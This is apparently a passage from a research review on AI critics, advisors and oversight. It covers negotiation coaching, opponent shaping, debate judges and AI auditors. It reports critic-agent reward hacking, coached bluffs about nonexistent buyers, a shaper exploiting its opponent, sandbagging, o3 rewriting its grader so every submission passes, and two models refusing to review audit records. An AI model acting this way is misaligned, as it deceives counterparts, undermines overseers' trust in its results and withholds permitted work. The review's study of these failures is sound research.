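The logarithm gives the critic more reward for the same improvement when the attempt already scores well. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. With a plain difference between scores, the critic would earn little for finding the last small faults in a good attempt. When Li and colleagues used the plain difference, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, fell from 90.0 to 86.7.

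On WebShop, the critiques became more specific during training. The share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second attempt with a critique improved the score by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 for a second attempt without one. Part of that difference may arise because the critic had seen the official score, which wasn't available for second attempts without a critique.

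### What joint training gains and risks

Li and colleagues compared ECHO with training the agent alone and with training the agent alongside a frozen critic. For Qwen3-4B, the final scores were:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Web search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Agent with frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Agent and critic together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

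Joint training was best on all four, and took only 11% to 25% longer than training the agent alone. On ScienceWorld, the frozen critic lowered the agent's score by more than 10 points. A larger agent, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 9 points lower on ScienceWorld with a frozen critic, but 3 points higher on ALFWorld.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to staleness. But the critic was frozen from the start and never trained on these tasks, so it may always have been a bad critic. To separate the two explanations, they would need to train a critic on the early agent, freeze it, and then continue training the agent. The MuSiQue experiment with the retrained agent comes closer to that test.

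A fixed critic can also help while an agent learns. Yang and colleagues kept their critic fixed and fine-tuned the agent in three rounds on successful runs, including examples of how to act on critiques. With the critic, the agent averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent given three rounds of similar fine-tuning without a critic. Most of the advantage came from ScienceWorld (78.4 against 41.4), while on WebShop the agent without a critic did slightly better. The critic had learned from expert runs, which may be why its critiques still helped after the agent had improved so much.

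Training both the critic and the agent doesn't always help. In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) train the critic first, then train the agent to respond to it, and can repeat the cycle. On a set of yes/no reading questions with Llama-3-8B, a discussion among untrained copies of the model scored 81.1%. Training only the critic raised this to 83.4%, training only the agent to 86.7%, and training both to 88.7%, so most of the gain on this test came from training the agent. A second cycle lowered the average score in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 51.0% on a general knowledge test after one cycle, compared with 57.8% for untrained copies. Estornell and colleagues therefore use a separate set of questions to decide when to stop training.

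Untrained critics tended to agree with wrong answers, while trained ones were more willing to disagree and gave more detailed reasons. Whether this carries over to other subjects is unknown, because each pair was trained and tested on the same kind of question.

A more serious risk is that the agent and the critic learn the same mistake. In ECHO, both rewards come from one score, and Li and colleagues warn that if that score is biased or incomplete, both models could learn to reward hack. Suppose a shopping score gives credit for matching the words in a request, even if the product is wrong. The critic would get a higher reward for recommending products with the right words in their titles, and the agent would get a higher reward for buying them. The bad advice would probably spread quickly, because late in training the agent dealt with the critic's complaint in at least 90% of the attempts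 that Li and colleagues could classify. The critic would be unlikely to object, because it is instructed to treat the official score as absolutely correct.

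## Experiments with advice in repeated games

Unlike a maths problem, an opponent in a game may react when an agent gets better advice. Experiments on advice in games therefore need to measure both players' payoffs for long enough to detect any reaction. Most of the experiments in this section do only part of this.

### Coaching one side of a bargain

The most direct test is *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), in which two models haggled over the price of a balloon while a third, the critic, coached one of them. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each round, the critic read the coached player's conversations and wrote three suggestions, and the player then bargained again with the suggestions and the old conversations in its prompt. The critic always used the same model as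 the player it coached, and the opponent was always GPT-3.5.

Some models couldn't use the critic's advice at all. Cohere's model could not bargain sensibly, and as a seller it turned down $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could follow the rules, but the advice did not change how it played. Claude Instant improved for one round at most, and only as a seller. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 could improve over several rounds, although only GPT-4 kept improving for all five.

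For three of the models, Fu and colleagues also compared the critic with human advice. They wrote ten general bargaining tips in advance and gave the seller three of them at random. The average sale prices over 500 games were:

| Seller | Before advice | After random human tips | After the critic's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
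| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

The random tips raised the price by $1.22 on average and the critic raised it by $1.20, so reading the conversation doesn't seem to have made the critic's advice more useful. Some of the increase may not come from advice at all. The comparison doesn't include sellers who played again without advice, and the seller in Fu and colleagues' sample game also promises to beat its previous price of $16. Aiming for a higher price might raise the result even without tips.

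Buyers were harder to coach. The price fell by only $0.20 and $0.50 for the two weaker models, but by $1.20 for Claude 1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4.

As sellers pushed for higher prices, more negotiations ended without a deal. Fu and colleagues plot this decline but don't give the figures, which matter because the average price covers only completed sales. Suppose the balloon costs the seller $10. Selling at $16 in 95% of games earns an average of $5.70 per game, while selling at $18 in 70% of games earns $5.60. If coaching moved a seller from the first result to the second, the study would count it as an improvement even though the seller earned slightly less.

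The opponent also kept no memory of earlier rounds, so only the coached player could learn from them. A bluff that works once against such an opponent can work every time. In the sample game, the critic told the seller to mention other interested buyers, and elsewhere a coached buyer claimed to have seen a similar balloon for $14 at another store, although the game had no other buyers or stores. Unlike the suppliers in the example at the start, GPT-3.5 could not learn over repeated rounds to discount the bluffs.

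### Giving the buyer a score to aim for

Two later studies got more deals as well as better prices. They are Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, and an expanded version, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. What they call feedback is a scoring formula in the buyer's own prompt, so there is no separate critic. The buyer guesses the seller's cost, works out what each possible price would score, and uses the result to decide what to offer. The score is

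$$1.01\,\frac{B-P}{B-C} \;+\; 0.88\,\frac{A-P}{A-C} \;+\; 1.10\,S$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ the price paid, $C$ the seller's cost and $A$ the seller's first asking price. $S$ measures how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. The researchers chose the weights to match people's choices between pairs of negotiations.

If a camera cost the seller $400 and has an asking price of $550, a buyer who can spend $500 scores about 2.2 by buying it for $450, about 1.4 by paying the full $500, and 0 by walking away. The formula therefore gives the buyer a strong reason to close the deal, unlike Fu and colleagues' instruction to get a better price. In the 2025 study, Oh and colleagues report that deal rates rose by 19.3% for GPT-4o and by 14.4% for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5.

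A higher score is weak evidence of better bargaining because the buyer could see the scoring formula. The 2026 study also reports the buyer's profit, which is its budget minus the price, or zero if there was no deal. The table gives the average profit per negotiation, with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in brackets. The seller was DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Buyer | No formula | Formula | Fixed price schedule |
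|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 (99.6%) | $30.70 (99.1%) | $25.10 (50.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 (100%) | $24.10 (99.8%) | $6.30 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 (99.8%) | $19.60 (99.8%) | $40.60 (67.1%) |

All three buyers made more money with the formula. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made twice as much again with a simple schedule that started at half the budget and steadily raised the offer, even though a third of those negotiations failed. Apparently the model had been conceding far too much, and the formula corrected only part of that.

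The formula mostly moved money from the seller to the buyer, GPT-5.1. With the formula, GPT-5.1 closed almost the same share of deals, but its average price fell by $8.50 and its profit rose by $8.20. Oh and colleagues do not report the seller's profit, but it must have fallen.

The buyer may benefit from thinking about the seller rather than from the calculation. In another test, the researchers left out the formula and told the buyer to consider the seller's lowest acceptable price, flexibility and likely reaction to the next offer. GPT-4o's score rose from 1.120 to 1.636 with this prompt, compared with 1.606 with the formula. The size of the gain is uncertain for some models. GPT-4o mini scored 1.450 with the formula in both papers, but without it scored 1.393 in the first and 1.143 in the second.

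Each negotiation was a single sale, and most of the settings allowed both sides to deceive. As with the balloon, a buyer who lied had no later sale in which the lie could hurt them.

### CICERO as an advisor to people

Reputation matters much more in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. A player rarely does well without allies. CICERO, an AI system from Meta, plays the game very well and can negotiate in ordinary language. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an advisor for human players.

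The advisor worked out which moves CICERO would make and which messages it would send in the player's position, and showed them to the player as suggestions. It updated them whenever the player sent a message. In every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to get suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. They ran 12 games with 41 players, some of whom had never played before. These are the shares of suggestions that players accepted:

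| | Moves | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

How often players accepted advice is a poor measure of how much it influenced them. Novices' first choice of moves in a turn already matched 80% of the advised orders on average, and that share then fell by 10% before the turn ended. Players also reworded suggested messages and sent them as their own, and some veterans got ideas from advice they didn't follow.

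Gu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Getting no advice was associated with a slight disadvantage of about 0.05 of a centre. Suggested moves were associated with a small gain, and suggested moves and messages together with a larger one. Novices who got both did about as well as veterans. Players who got only suggested messages did worse.

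The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of players without it, but twelve games are few for effects this small. CICERO also filled the remaining seats and won eight of the games. An advisor that plays like several of the opponents may be unusually good at predicting them.

The result for messages is the hardest to interpret. A promise made this turn might help the player three turns later, when the player has a different kind of advice, and a turn-by-turn regression can't attribute that benefit to the message. The advice may also have been bad. In one game, a player had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. The advisor suggested messages to deflect Russia's complaint about the attack, but the player ignored them, asked Turkey for support and kept Warsaw. Gu and colleagues also found that when a player wanted an alliance, the advisor sometimes recommended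 moves that the would-be ally would see as hostile. They suspect the advice suited CICERO's plans better than the player's.

### Mediators and contracts that bind the players

A player can ignore advice from a coach or CICERO, but not an arrangement that takes over the player's move or changes the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such arrangements in *social dilemmas*, games like the prisoner's dilemma where everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. Six models played four of these games. Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected.

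In one arrangement, players can hand their move over to a mediator, which announces its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, if B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so delegating and defecting give A the same payoff. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting. This works only because the mediator makes the move itself, unlike the one in the game of chicken.

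The other arrangement is a contract that moves points between the players. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has to give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns $5 - 3 = 2$, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns $0 + 3 = 3$, which is more than the 1 from defecting too. Each player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

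Each model wrote its own proposal for a mediator or contract, the players voted, and they then played under the winner. Tewolde and colleagues compared these mediators and contracts with repeating the game and with a reputation system, in which players change partners every round but can see the new partner's record. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with above-average payoffs become more common over time.

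| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These results suggest that an AI model can help more by designing the rules than by telling a player what to do. One good proposal is often enough, since everyone can vote for it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, everyone delegating to the mediator was an equilibrium for 80% to 89% of the mediators the models proposed. However, Tewolde and colleagues did not test an advisor who couldn't bind the players, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from binding them. Repeating the game without a third party also achieved more than half of the possible gain.

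The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. A contract can raise the group's total payoff while transferring points to whichever model judges contracts better.

### Lessons that lowered later payoffs

Advice that was right for one game can do harm in the next. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a series of games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the records and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which was added to the earlier lessons in the players' prompts. The series began with a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players and a similar game for four, followed by a short game about contributing to a common pot.

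The last game was the one that counted. In each of ten rounds, each player got 20 tokens and chose how many to put in the pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players. A token in the pot therefore returned only 0.4 to the player who put it there, but 1.6 to the group. Players could then punish each other, paying one token to take three from someone else. The average payoffs were:

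| Preparation | Tokens per player |
|---|---|
| All the games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |
| None | 211.7 |
| Contribution game only, with its lesson | 199.0 |
| All the games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All the games in order, with lessons | 153.6 |

The full set of lessons lowered payoffs by 27% compared with no preparation. Players given neutral lessons, such as a reminder to consider the options carefully, are a more informative comparison because they went through the same games. They earned 63% more than players given Claude's lessons, so the content of Claude's lessons seems to have lowered payoffs.

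The rules show how bad 153.6 is. If $C$ is the average number of tokens a player contributes over the ten rounds, and $S$ the average number a player spends on punishment, the average payoff is

$$200 + 0.6\,C - 4\,S$$

because each token spent on punishment costs the group four. Players who contributed nothing and punished nobody would have earned 200. The players with the full set of lessons must therefore have spent at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment, and lost more by it than they gained from whatever they contributed.

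Claude's lessons were reasonable summaries of the short games. One was that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy", which is sound advice for three rounds with no way to punish. But the players applied it in a ten-round game with punishment, where cooperation had a much better chance. Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from players given the full lessons, and in under 5% from players given neutral ones.

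They acknowledge that they chose a gloomy series of games, and that lessons from games where cooperation pays might have helped. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because players without lessons in a separate experiment averaged 184.4 tokens in what appears to be the same final game, 27 less than the unprepared group in this experiment. The full-lesson group did worse than both of those groups.

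That separate experiment also shows that counting cooperative moves isn't enough, because players can cooperate more and earn less. When players could send each other one word before each round, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Other players exploited and punished those who signalled that they would cooperate. In a different game, where nobody gains by defecting when the rest of the group cooperates, one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

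### Opponent shaping

Claude wrote its lessons without any reward for what the players did next. In *opponent shaping*, by contrast, a player learns to influence how another player learns. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two players and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner treats the other player as fixed and changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA learner expects the other player to take a learning step of its own, and raises the payoff it will get after that step:

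$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two players' steps, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a payoff rises fastest. The other player's step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, so the first player can change what the other one learns. For small steps, the direction of the update is roughly

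$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$$

The first term is the ordinary learner's update. The second multiplies the effect of player 1's change on player 2's learning by the effect of that learning on player 1's payoff.

For example, let $x$ be how generous player 1 is and $y$ how generous player 2 is. Each unit of $x$ lowers player 1's payoff by one point and each unit of $y$ raises it by four, so $V_1 = 4y - x$. Player 2's payoff is $V_2 = xy - y^2/2$, which is highest when player 2 matches player 1. If player 1 is an ordinary learner, it treats $y$ as fixed and becomes less generous, because raising $x$ then only lowers its payoff. A LOLA learner also counts the effect of $x$ on player 2's next step, which is $0.5(x - y)$ when $\eta = 0.5$. Raising $x$ by one unit therefore raises $y$ by half a unit, which brings player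 1 two points. The net effect is $-1 + 2 = +1$, so the LOLA learner becomes more generous.

LOLA requires knowledge of how the other player learns, and it looks only one step ahead. It also relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate and impractical for language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method that avoids these problems. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, play five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the opponent, updates its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five. The shaper's reward is its total payoff, so training favours play that leads the opponent to learn behaviour useful to the shaper. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred.

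The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts a hare is sure of a smaller reward.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
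| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper started out fairly cooperative, cut back sharply, held steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest of its cooperation. The opponent's own learning eventually led it to cooperate almost all the time with a shaper that defected, even though the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting.

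In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players because the shaper's best outcome was also the opponent's. In the last game, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. The opponent's payoffs stayed the same, but it learned to cooperate too. Whether the method produced exploitation or cooperation therefore depended on the shaper's payoffs. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs doesn't automatically produce mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered this option and found that it moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects.

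These results apply to advisors only by analogy, because the shaper is a co-player. It makes one of the two moves that determine each outcome and can reward or punish the agent's moves, whereas an advisor can only send messages, which the agent can ignore. The experiment also used only one small model, which chose between two actions by outputting a single token and never exchanged messages. The analogy is closest for an advisor whose training reward covers a long period in which the agent is also learning, because such an advisor can gain from making the agent dependent.

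### Whose payoff improved

A coach that improves one player's results may make the other player worse off or lower their combined results. The table compares these effects across the studies. Some entries are inferred from the rules of the game because those studies measured only one player's results.

| Study | Player with help, or shaper | Other players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Better prices, profit unknown | Worse prices | Lower whenever a deal fails |
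| Oh and colleagues, 2026 | Higher | Lower by about as much | About the same |
| Gu and colleagues | Slightly higher with suggested moves | Lower once all centres have owners | Fixed by the board |
| Tewolde and colleagues, mediators and contracts | Higher on average, but unequal | Everyone is under the same rules | Higher |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Lower | Everyone got the lessons | Lower |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Much higher | Much lower | Higher |
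| Garcia Segura and colleagues, stag hunt | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The players' combined payoff can also be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rose from 2.0 to about 4.1 per round when one player was a shaper, even though the opponent lost nearly everything. Mutual cooperation would have given them about 6. In bargaining, a coach for one side can raise the combined payoff only by saving deals that would otherwise have failed, because a change in price only transfers money between the two sides.

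None of these experiments gives one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma its own critic while leaving the other player free to remember and respond. Madmoun and Lahlou come closest, but they gave lessons to every player, and did so between games. Such an experiment would need a control group without a critic, both players' total scores over the whole game, and another game after the critic is removed. Most importantly, the opponent would have to remember earlier rounds. If the researchers erased its memory after every round, as Fu and colleagues did, a critic that always recommended defection would look excellent.

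## Experiments on whether critique works as oversight

The experiments so far scored critics and advisors by what the agent solved or earned. Experiments on oversight instead measure whether the critic helps the overseer.

### What oversight needs

The overseer has to set the standard, because an agent's payoff may reward things that the overseer would forbid. The critic has to see the behaviour that matters, and it shouldn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Someone needs the power to stop the agent or correct its work. The arrangement also has to keep working when the agent gains from being misjudged. Here is how three familiar arrangements compare:

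| | Negotiation coach | Code reviewer | Veto on commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Whoever defined the agent's payoff | The developers | The overseer |
| What it sees | The negotiation | The code, and sometimes test results | Only the commands that reach it |
| Separate errors | Unlikely if coach and agent are the same model | Depends on the choice of model | Depends on the choice of model |
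| Power to stop or correct | None | None, unless the code needs its approval | Can stop, but not correct |
| If the agent gains from being misjudged | The coach wants the same thing as the agent | The agent can ignore it, or write code that looks sound | The agent can disguise a command or avoid the check |

The coach does badly on almost every row, no matter how good its advice is. The veto does best but covers only part of what the agent does.

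Optional advice is arguably a weak form of oversight. An agent that makes honest mistakes has no reason to hide them, so a reviewer with no power can still get many of them fixed. The reviewer's objections also leave a record, so a person who never looks at an agent's code could still look at the warnings that the agent overrode. Similarly, an outside auditor can't run a company, but managers care about the auditor's opinion because shareholders read it.

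This seems right, but the oversight then comes from the person who reads the warnings. If only the agent reads them, they can catch accidents but not misconduct, because an agent that benefits from a flaw can leave it in.

### Early critics that advised people

In the two best-known early experiments, the critic's comments went to people checking a model's work. These people, too, were free to ignore the comments, but they had no stake in the work passing.

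Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long text. Some of these reviewers also saw up to eight critiques by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. To know some of the flaws in advance, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot error. Reviewers found that error 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

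The people who had planted the errors also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from assisted reviewers and 73% of those from unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers made more objections, averaging 0.96 valid ones per summary compared with 0.62 without help, so invalid objections must also have risen, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. An overseer who has to look into each objection would find more real flaws but also spend more time on invalid ones.

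Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An overseer who only reads the critiques would not learn about those flaws.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code rather than summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, checking that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Other contractors reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people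 had rated "flawless".

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by generating many critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the critique's predicted quality rating, $h$ is the number of passages it objects to, and $\lambda$ is a number that the developer chooses. Raising $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. The choice of $\lambda$ is therefore a choice about how many false objections the overseer will put up with.

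Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. So they mainly filtered out false objections, and if CriticGPT missed a bug, they probably missed it too.

Critics have become much better at finding errors since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI models could detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% in early 2025, and in July 2026 one model found 99% in papers with a single error. If models can find nearly every error of this kind, the harder part of oversight is how the overseer responds to their objections.

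### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with an AI judge weaker than the model it was judging. The stronger model answered a question and argued for its answer. In *debate*, a second copy of that model acted as critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer, and argued for its own view. In *consultancy*, the judge saw only the first copy's argument. In both conditions, the judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

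The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no evidence that the judge couldn't see.

A judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate if 70% of the answers are correct, so Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* instead, which is based on

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

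For correct answers, $P$ is the share of the judge's "correct" labels that are right, and $R$ is the share of correct answers that the judge labels correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of $1.4/1.7 \approx 0.82$ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts, among those the researchers reviewed, in which the judge had done its own checking.

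| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

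Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the judge did better in consultancy. In all three successful pairs, judges became less likely to accept wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the more important error to avoid if the verdicts will be used as training rewards.

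Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. Because neither condition occurred without the other in these five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more, or whether both just come with more capable models.

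*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same authors, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree of $n$ nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible total is $n + (n-1) = 2n-1$, which comes from a star, where one root is attached to $n-1$ leaves. The root's subtree contains all $n$ nodes, and each leaf's contains one. The program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

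In the failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when $n=0$. The judge wrote out a table of checks, invented a special case for $n=0$ that wasn't in the code, and confidently dismissed the warning. It had everything it needed to find the bug but didn't step through the code.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing all the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and in the successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, one critique seems to work about as well as a whole debate and takes less computation.

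Rebuttals may matter more when the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge that was given a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without one. The paper treats this as tentative, and the weakened judge's verdicts still got worse during training at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

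### People who checked and became more confident

Human judges have so far been harder to help. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

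Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well as either group.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Some of this could be reasonable, since failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. But a good reasoner would become *less* confident in wrong answers on average. Say an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and never for right ones. A reader who finds nothing should become slightly more confident:

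$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.79$$

A reader who finds a contradiction should lower their confidence in the answer to 0. Average confidence across all the wrong answers would then fall from 75% to $0.8 \times 0.79 \approx 63\%$. In the experiment it rose, which supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias. One participant who ended up wrong explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

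GPT-4's advice was mediocre. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants' research was of some use, because they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

In an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. After reanalysing the conversations, Recchia and colleagues suggest that, on the test of factual knowledge, people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

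A simple calculation shows how well that could work. Suppose that a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and that the model is right on 60% of any group of questions. Answering what they know and deferring on the rest gives

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$$

This beats both the model's 60% and what the person could score by guessing on the other questions, even though the person never evaluated any of the model's output. If a better model makes mistakes only on questions the person can't answer, the person will catch none of them.

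Participants in the 2022 experiment averaged 4.5 turns of conversation on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. This fits the explanation, but harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. The reanalysis found no such pattern on a reading test, where people didn't have time to read the story and so rarely knew the answer already.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model. The model alone got 75% right, the people got 69%, and people who first read arguments for both answers got 73%. According to a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the two-sided arguments did help when the model was wrong.

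The debate results are compatible with these findings, because an objection is only useful if the judge can check it. Elasky and colleagues' successful judges were capable models that could trace a counterexample through a program, while Recchia and colleagues' were people outside their field with 20 minutes to research a point of surgery or law. Recchia and colleagues didn't test multi-round debate, but they knew of no public experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply hearing from a frontier model that chose which answer to defend.

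### AI auditors and false alarms

Companies can't have people read everything their agents do, so they increasingly ask AI models to look for misconduct. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested this on records of agents working on software and research tasks. The records came from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The AI auditors looked for reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing a task badly).

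When the alarm threshold was set so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor flagged one of the easy cases, in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records at all.

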